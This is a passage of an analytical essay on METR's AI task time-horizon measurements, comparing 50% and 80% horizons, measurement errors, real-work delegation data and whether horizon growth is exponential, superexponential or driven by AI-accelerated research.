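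METR also tested work that no program can score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

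METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. But METR's Matt Putz told the magazine he expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. The doubling times above therefore describe work whose answers a program can check.

### Whether 50% and 80% horizons have grown together

If falling per-step error drives progress and the shape of the success curve stays the same, horizons at every success level should grow by the same factor. Until early 2025, the 50% and 80% horizons grew by nearly the same factor. Between GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 50% horizon grew 93-fold, from 36 seconds to 56 minutes, and the 80% horizon grew 90-fold, from 10 seconds to 15 minutes.

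The 80% horizon then grew more slowly than the 50% horizon. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon in the original suite grew by a factor of five, while the 80% horizon grew by a factor of about 1.75. The 80% horizon was a quarter of the 50% horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about a fifth for o3 and GPT-5, and about a tenth for both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The two horizons therefore grew at similar rates between the last two models.

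This could mean agents' ability to do longer tasks improved faster than their consistency on shorter ones, but it could also come from how METR fits its curves. If Opus 4.6 had not failed any task under 15 minutes, METR's fit would have put the model's 80% horizon at about a quarter of its 50% horizon, close to the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

METR also tried fitting a single slope to all models instead of a separate one for each. Of the methods it compared, this one best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit, which suggests that the differences in slope between models are mostly noise. A shared slope makes the 80% horizon the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model, so the two have to grow at the same rate, and their matching growth is not evidence that reliability kept pace.

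METR's main chart page still describes the two trends as very similar. In its January 2026 note, METR called the 80% horizon "kind of an afterthought" and said that a more flexible curve would be better. Moss's reanalysis puts the 80% horizons at about a tenth of METR's estimates, while the statistician who replied to it puts recent ones at about twice METR's estimates.

The two horizons clearly grew together until early 2025. The later gap is weak evidence that they have separated, because it depends on only a few models and on slopes that METR cannot measure well.

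### How far to trust the numbers

The record is weakest on the long tasks that now determine the best models' horizons. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more. People had successfully completed only 5 of them under timed conditions, and METR estimated the length of the other 26. According to Faisal, most human times in the November 2026 suite are also estimates.

The longest recorded task times are more likely than others to be overestimates, because overestimating a task's time helps place it among the longest. METR tested how much this matters by treating every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. Recent models' 50% horizons fell by 10% to 15%, and some stayed above eight hours, so a few badly overestimated tasks do not explain the long horizons.

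The software that runs the agents also matters. When METR ran the original tasks on its new system, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164, and o3's fell from 94 to 78. Both changes are well within the confidence intervals, and METR attributes most of the differences between its two suites to the tasks and to random variation between runs.

The most direct check of the trend came from ErnestScribbler on 29 November 2026. It accounted for the uncertainty in human times and for people who tried a task and failed, whom METR leaves out when it calculates those times.

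Including the uncertainty widened the confidence intervals on horizons by 14%. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because when some people fail a task, the times of those who finished understate its difficulty. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, since an error shared by all tasks changes the horizons but not their growth rate.

A bias that grows with task length would change the doubling time. METR may have introduced one by giving harder tasks to stronger people, but ErnestScribbler could not test this with public data. If the people who did the longest tasks were twice as fast as those who did the short ones, METR would have recorded the longest tasks at half their proper length, and the best models' horizons would be about twice as long as measured.

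That would add one doubling to the roughly 14 between GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and shorten the average doubling time by about 6%. But only about 7.5 doublings separate Claude 3 Opus from Opus 4.6, so the doubling time over that period would fall by about 12%. This kind of error affects recent growth rates more than the trend since 2019.

The growth rate since 2019 is therefore much better established than the rate over the last two years or any single model's horizon. All three were measured on METR's tasks, and the results differ for work inside AI companies.

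### Records from real work

In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its models completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks its staff delegated to them, up from 23% in March. It acknowledged that models do worse on such work than on METR's original tasks. Naam compared OpenAI's data, and similar data from Google, with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart. According to Faisal's summary, Naam estimated the 80% horizon in real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. He also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated trend.

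Naam records three objections:

- The general capability index he used to extrapolate METR's horizons may not be ideal for the purpose.
- Anthropic, which has published little comparable data, may be far ahead of the other two companies.
- Some of the delegated tasks may have been impossible.

The first objection has some merit. His extrapolation gives the best models on 1 September an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. METR's 50% horizons are usually four to six times as long as its 80% horizons, so this implies a 50% horizon of more than 100 hours, while METR's November figure for recent models was about 40 hours. A 50% horizon of 40 hours would normally mean an 80% horizon of 4 to 10 hours, depending on the slope. That is still at least 15 times what Naam found at OpenAI, so a better extrapolation would reduce the gap but not close it.

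Impossible tasks would distort the 80% horizon more than the 50% horizon. If 15% of the tasks at every length were impossible and agents failed at a constant rate on the rest, the measured 80% horizon would be 73% too short and the 50% horizon would be 23% too short.

OpenAI's success rates also suggest faster growth than Naam's 80% horizons do. If success in real work falls with task length about as steeply as it does on METR's curve for Opus 4.6, a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours implies a 50% horizon of roughly two hours and an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes, which is close to Naam's estimate. On the same curve, the rise from 23% to 46% would mean that the horizon doubled about two and a half times in seven or eight months, similar to METR's recent pace. Both findings can be right if most of the growth came before June. However, the slope in this calculation comes from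 a benchmark, and staff may have started to delegate different kinds of tasks as the models improved.

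## Whether shorter doubling times are evidence of divergence

Horizons took about seven months to double before 2024 and have taken three to four months since. Doubling times would shorten like this if horizons were diverging, but also if growth had sped up once and then continued exponentially at the faster rate.

### Three curves through the same points

The table shows what three curves predict if the best 50% horizon in November 2026 was about 40 hours.

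| Curve | Next doubling times | 50% horizon in November 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| One exponential since 2019, with noise | about 6.5 months each | about 45 hours |
| Two exponentials that meet in 2024 | about 3.6 months each | about 400 hours |
| A curve that keeps bending upward, each doubling taking 10% less time | 3.2, 2.9, 2.6, 2.4 months and so on | about 840 hours, and infinite in mid-2029 |

The forecast in the first row is low because today's models are well above the long-run trend line. If horizons had doubled every 196 days since GPT-2's two seconds, they would have reached only 12 hours by November 2026. If the long-run trend is right, the recent models' longer horizons are due to luck or measurement error, and the line will take another year to reach them.

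A measurement in late 2027 could rule out the single exponential but could hardly distinguish between the other two curves. They would be only one doubling apart by then, and METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spans more than three and a half doublings. Even if doubling times kept shrinking, that would not prove divergence, because they can shrink forever without the horizon becoming infinite.

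Past doubling times are more informative. The next table uses the best horizons at the start and end of each period, taken from Time Horizon 1.1 where that suite covers them.

| Period | Best 50% horizon | Doublings | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to March 2023 | 2 seconds to 3.5 minutes | 6.7 | 7.3 months |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 3.5 to 4 minutes | 0.2 | about 5 years |
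| March 2024 to February 2025 | 4 to 60 minutes | 3.9 | 3.0 months |
| February 2025 to February 2026 | 60 minutes to 12 hours | 3.6 | 3.2 months |
| February to November 2026 | 12 to about 40 hours | 1.7 | up to 5.5 months |

Growth in task horizons sped up once, in the spring of 2024, after a year with almost no progress, and has not clearly sped up since. If each doubling had taken 10% less time than the one before, the average doubling time would have fallen from 3.0 months to about 2.0 in the following year and to 1.5 after that.

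These averages are rough. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was 66 hours, the top of its interval, the fourth row would show 1.9 months, as the bending curve requires. The last row compares results from two task suites, and it overstates the doubling time if the newest models came out well before METR published its results. Even so, the table gives no evidence that doubling times keep shrinking.

### What formal tests have found

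In its March 2025 paper, METR used models released since early 2019 to compare a straight line, an exponential and a hyperbola, which diverges. It reported that the exponential fitted much better than the other two. The data ended about a year after the pace changed, so the test provided little evidence about where the faster growth would lead.

METR also rejects a logistic trend, which would level off at a ceiling. Growth has not slowed, and the early part of a logistic curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. Forecasts of divergence have the same weakness, because a hyperbola also looks much like an exponential until shortly before it diverges.

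In a later test, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (February 2026), Moss fitted four trends in ability to the Time Horizon 1.1 results. All four predicted individual results about equally well, but their forecasts were years apart.

| Trend in ability | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential horizons) | September 2028 | July 2032 |
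| Quadratic (superexponential) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Power law (free to bend either way) | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date. The estimate barely moved from his starting assumption, so the data contained almost no information about the date.

A METR researcher replied that results going back to 2019 would favour the straight line or a power law with a slight upward bend. When Moss added the older models, the four trends again fitted about equally well, but the data still had a visible kink that no single smooth curve could follow.

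Korenblit, a data science undergraduate, fitted two connected straight lines and found that the bend between them fell in early 2024. The second line was almost eight times as steep as the first. When he compared this fit with a single straight line, the bent version received 64% of the weight, which he called "a lean, not a clear win". Much of the difference in slope comes from the flat year after GPT-4, a period with only a few models in the data.

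The evidence against a single exponential also depends on which task suite is used. For models since 2023, METR's confidence interval for the doubling time includes the long-run figure of 196 days on the original tasks but not on the newer ones. The pace has therefore probably changed, but no published fit shows that it is still increasing.

### How much weight a superexponential fit deserves

Soon after GPT-5 came out in August 2025, Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, argued that forecasters should give a superexponential fit to METR's 50% horizons no more than about 5% weight. He objected only to extrapolating the rate at which the trend was getting steeper. He accepted that growth might be faster in the near future than in the recent past, and he thought superexponential growth fairly likely eventually, once AI speeds up AI research.

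His main reason was that the recent models were all reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Developers used very little computing power for this training at first, so they could expand it quickly. Once it uses about as much computing power as older kinds of training, its growth has to slow to match theirs.

He also argued from theory that an agent working on tasks twice as long gets feedback half as often, so training it should take about twice as much compute. Exponential growth in compute would then produce exponential growth in horizons. He added that complicated measures like this one often speed up or slow down for incidental reasons, so a temporary cause was the better guess even before anyone had identified one.

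One of the *AI 2027* forecasters mostly agreed about the data. He said the group included a superexponential option for conceptual reasons, and that the measurements did little to distinguish it from an exponential. The remaining disagreement was about whether long tasks depend on general skills that, once learned, make further doublings easy.

Hilton doubted that such skills exist. He thought a project of ten million person-years seemed meaningfully harder than ten projects of one million, because someone has to combine the ten intricate results. He compared the argument to expecting that chess programs, having mastered tactics, would gain rating points more easily at 3,400 than at 2,400, which they did not. The forecaster replied that a rating of 3,400 is far beyond any person, whereas an AI that can do million-year tasks is roughly at the level of the best people, and ten million years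 would be a tiny further step. Neither had measurements of tasks anywhere near that long.

Hilton also proposed forecasting one year ahead by extending the exponential trend from the last year, and five years ahead by extending the trend from the last five. Greenblatt had put the 2025 doubling time at 135 days. Extending that trend for 15 months from GPT-5 gives 24 hours using GPT-5's original time horizon and 37 hours using its Time Horizon 1.1 estimate. METR's figure in November 2026 was about 40 hours, so a plain exponential forecast it well.

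This success does not refute the superexponential forecast in *AI 2027*, because exponential and superexponential curves are close at first. A commenter in tdo's thread called GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes strong evidence against that forecast, whose chart appeared to show four hours by the end of 2025. But the parameters that Lifland and Jurkovic published give about 33 minutes for August 2025 on the superexponential curve and 32 on an exponential with the same first doubling time, both slightly above GPT-5's result.

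In 2026 Hilton himself raised a possible counterexample from mathematics. Noam Brown of OpenAI had observed that AI moved in successive years from school problems that take a mathematician five seconds to competition problems that take one minute, then ten minutes, then 100 minutes at the International Mathematical Olympiad. At ten times a year, 15-hour problems would have come next. Instead, AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, well before Brown expected. If such a problem takes one mathematician even 2,000 hours, that is about ten doublings beyond the Olympiad.

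Hilton said that careful support for this jump would be substantial evidence against his position. However, the comparison has large gaps, since a famous solution is one success among an unknown number of attempts, while a horizon requires a stated success rate across many tasks. Developers may also have spent far more computing power on each problem. One commenter pointed out that a general index of AI's mathematical ability showed no obvious acceleration, apart from a possible jump with GPT-6 Astra. Hilton answered that human time could still have grown faster than exponentially, because AI and people find different problems hard.

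### Whether errors near zero caused the speed-up

Under the reliability argument, growth should accelerate as agents approach perfect reliability, but the one clear acceleration came when they were far from it. In March 2024 the best horizon was about four minutes. Assuming a constant failure rate, an agent with that horizon would have failed about 16% of one-minute tasks.

Since then, agents have become much more reliable, but the pace of horizon growth has not clearly changed again. If horizons are inversely proportional to the failure rate, that rate fell from about 17% per minute of human work in March 2024 to 1.2% in February 2025 and 0.1% in February 2026. The first fall was about 15 times the second in percentage points, but the rate fell by a similar factor each time, 15-fold and then 12-fold.

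If fewer slips caused the progress, which these figures can't show, the error rate has been falling by a roughly constant factor, which would not bring it to zero at a definite date. If it had instead kept falling by the same number of percentage points, it would have reached zero within weeks of February 2025.

### A one-time gain from reinforcement learning

Hilton's explanation implies that growth will slow again, as does *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's January 2026 update. It estimates that horizons have grown about tenfold a year since 2024, compared with about threefold before, and predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on compute. The gains from the faster period would remain. Two years of 3.5-month doublings leave horizons about ten times longer than two years of seven-month doublings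 would have.

Reinforcement learning may have kept the faster pace going, but reasoning models can't have started it, because it began before any were available. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. The slopes and intercepts that Hilton extracted from METR's original data imply that horizons had already risen from 6.5 minutes for Claude 3 Opus in March of that year to 18 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June, or one and a half doublings in three and a half months.

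The expected slowdown has not clearly begun. METR's newest doubling time, from November 2026, is still 3.6 months. But a recent slowdown can be missed when a trend is fitted over several models, and the average doubling time of up to 5.5 months since February 2026 is consistent with one.

Readers of *METR Time Horizons* noticed that the 80% horizon may have slowed earlier. On their reading of METR's chart, the horizon stagnated after GPT-4, rose quickly until o3 in April 2025, and then returned to its older slope. One of them suggested that reinforcement learning had by then become too expensive to expand tenfold again. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, likewise suspects that reinforcement learning's share of training compute is now too high to double. Neither had figures for company spending on it.

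If this explanation is right, the bend in 2024 can't be used to predict when the next one will come. A new technique could produce another burst of growth, and several bursts close together could look superexponential for a few years. Hilton therefore recommends using the longer trend for long forecasts, since it already includes any earlier bursts.

### Whether the ruler is uneven

Doubling times could also have shortened because models reached tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, a range in which Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly rises with task length.

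The explanation fits the dates in 2024 but can't account for what came before or after. The best models had horizons of about 4 minutes in March 2024, 18 in June and 30 in October, so they crossed most of the flat range during the year in which the pace changed. But GPT-4 was already in the range in March 2023, and horizons barely grew over the next year. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was well beyond it in February 2025, with a horizon of 60 minutes, and the next 3.6 doublings, up to Opus 4.6, took an average of 3.2 months each. Even if Opus 4.6's horizon was only 5.3 hours, the bottom of its interval, each doubling took less than five months on average.

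Another result weakens the explanation for 2024 as well. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's ability from its results on all tasks, without converting that ability into human time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons did. METR's method assumes that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time, so it fits a straight line through the flat range, and its horizons largely leave out the models' quick crossing of that range. The published doubling times therefore shortened because estimated ability rose faster, with little contribution from the flat range.

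Task length could still mislead forecasters later as a measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising evenly with task length, as it has so far. If month-long tasks turned out to be no harder than week-long ones, horizons could rise sharply without models improving any faster, and a check that assumes an even relationship would not reveal the cause.

*METR Time Horizons* supports its case with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number and also rose about twice as fast from early 2024 as it had before. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) raises the broader objection that the two measures may share an error instead of confirming each other. Researchers design benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time, so a change in the benchmarks can look like a change in the models.

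He also shows that measured progress depends heavily on the scale used for capability. If capability were proportional to the horizon in minutes, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all earlier progress combined. His objection applies to claims that capability itself is accelerating. It matters less for the claim that horizons will become infinite, because that claim is about human time and its truth doesn't depend on how ability is scaled.

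### AI that speeds up AI research

Increasing research effort can make horizons grow faster whatever the per-step error rate, and agents that help build their successors would add to that effort. If every doubling of the horizon made research 11% faster, each doubling would take about 10% less time than the last, and the horizon would diverge in finite time.

The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR's staff reviewed internal data on models, training compute and headcount, and held about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

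According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That estimate is uncertain. Other ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than its pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

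Other developers' results are mixed. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of its production code. But in late November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building new models a major factor in recent gains.

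dprkay redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's scores in several ways. A jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope about 1.6 times as steep as before, also matched the data well. dprkay's own guess was that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and had only recently reached double. Since a straight line on the index corresponds to exponential growth in horizons, a series of ever steeper lines would be close to superexponential growth. dprkay also listed rival explanations, including more researchers and plain noise.

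Measured horizons have not yet accelerated this much. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours. METR's doubling time for models since 2024 was 89 days. At 1.9 times that pace, horizons would double every 47 days, and the best would have reached about 400 hours after ten months and 1,000 hours after a year. METR's figure of about 40 hours corresponds to a doubling time of roughly 100 to 120 days.

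Several things could explain the gap. The 40-hour figure includes OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, while the acceleration was measured at Anthropic. The figure also comes from a new task suite, and the relation between the index and horizons may not be constant. Until longer and better-timed tasks exist, the case for a research feedback loop depends more on Anthropic's index than on horizons.

Forecasters have changed their dates because of it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, interpret METR's assessment as implying a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even their most aggressive earlier forecast had given less than a 4% chance of that by November 2026. They all now expect that in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, there will be AI that a company would prefer to its entire human research staff.

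Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That result depends on compounding, because a one-time doubling of the pace halves the doubling time only once. Divergence requires each gain in capability to keep making research faster, without computing power or the time needed for experiments becoming the limit.

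### Evidence that would separate the causes

Researchers could test the reliability explanation directly by giving each new generation of models the same long chain of easy steps. If errors near zero cause superexponential growth, the time it takes the error per step to halve should keep shrinking. Sinha and colleagues' addition task would suit this test, but they compared models from 2025, not models released over several years. The test would also have to count repaired mistakes separately.

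Records of research effort would help identify a feedback loop by showing whether each halving of the error still takes the same amount of effort. Another test would be to compare companies that rely on AI for research to different degrees, if they published the data.

The ratio of 80% to 50% horizons is a weaker test. If fewer per-step errors had caused the faster doubling, the two horizons should have grown at the same rate. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon doubled every 3.2 months and the 80% horizon every five to six months, which suggests that reliability was not the main cause. But without Opus 4.6's few failures on short tasks, the 80% horizon's doubling time would have been under four months.

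The ratio shows no trend across the 14 earlier models in Hilton's table, which run from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their slopes (β) lie between 0.71 and 1.13 in no clear order, which puts the ratio between 0.14 and 0.29.

Hilton also showed why agents that never slip could have slopes near 1. If the hardest part of a task determines whether the agent succeeds, success follows the curve 1 / (1 + t/D) from the simple model of difficulty. A stable ratio therefore can't confirm that falling error rates drive the growth in task horizons.

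The most direct evidence of continued acceleration would be several more doublings, each faster than the last. METR's estimates of recent doubling times are uncertain by about 20% in either direction, so it would take around five doublings to detect a 10% reduction per doubling. Five doublings take 18 months at a constant 3.6 months each, or about 13 months if each takes 10% less time than the one before. After five doublings, the horizon would be near 1,300 hours, or almost eight months of full-time work. METR already has few timed human runs on tasks of eight hours or more, and timing people on projects that long would take longer than a doubling.
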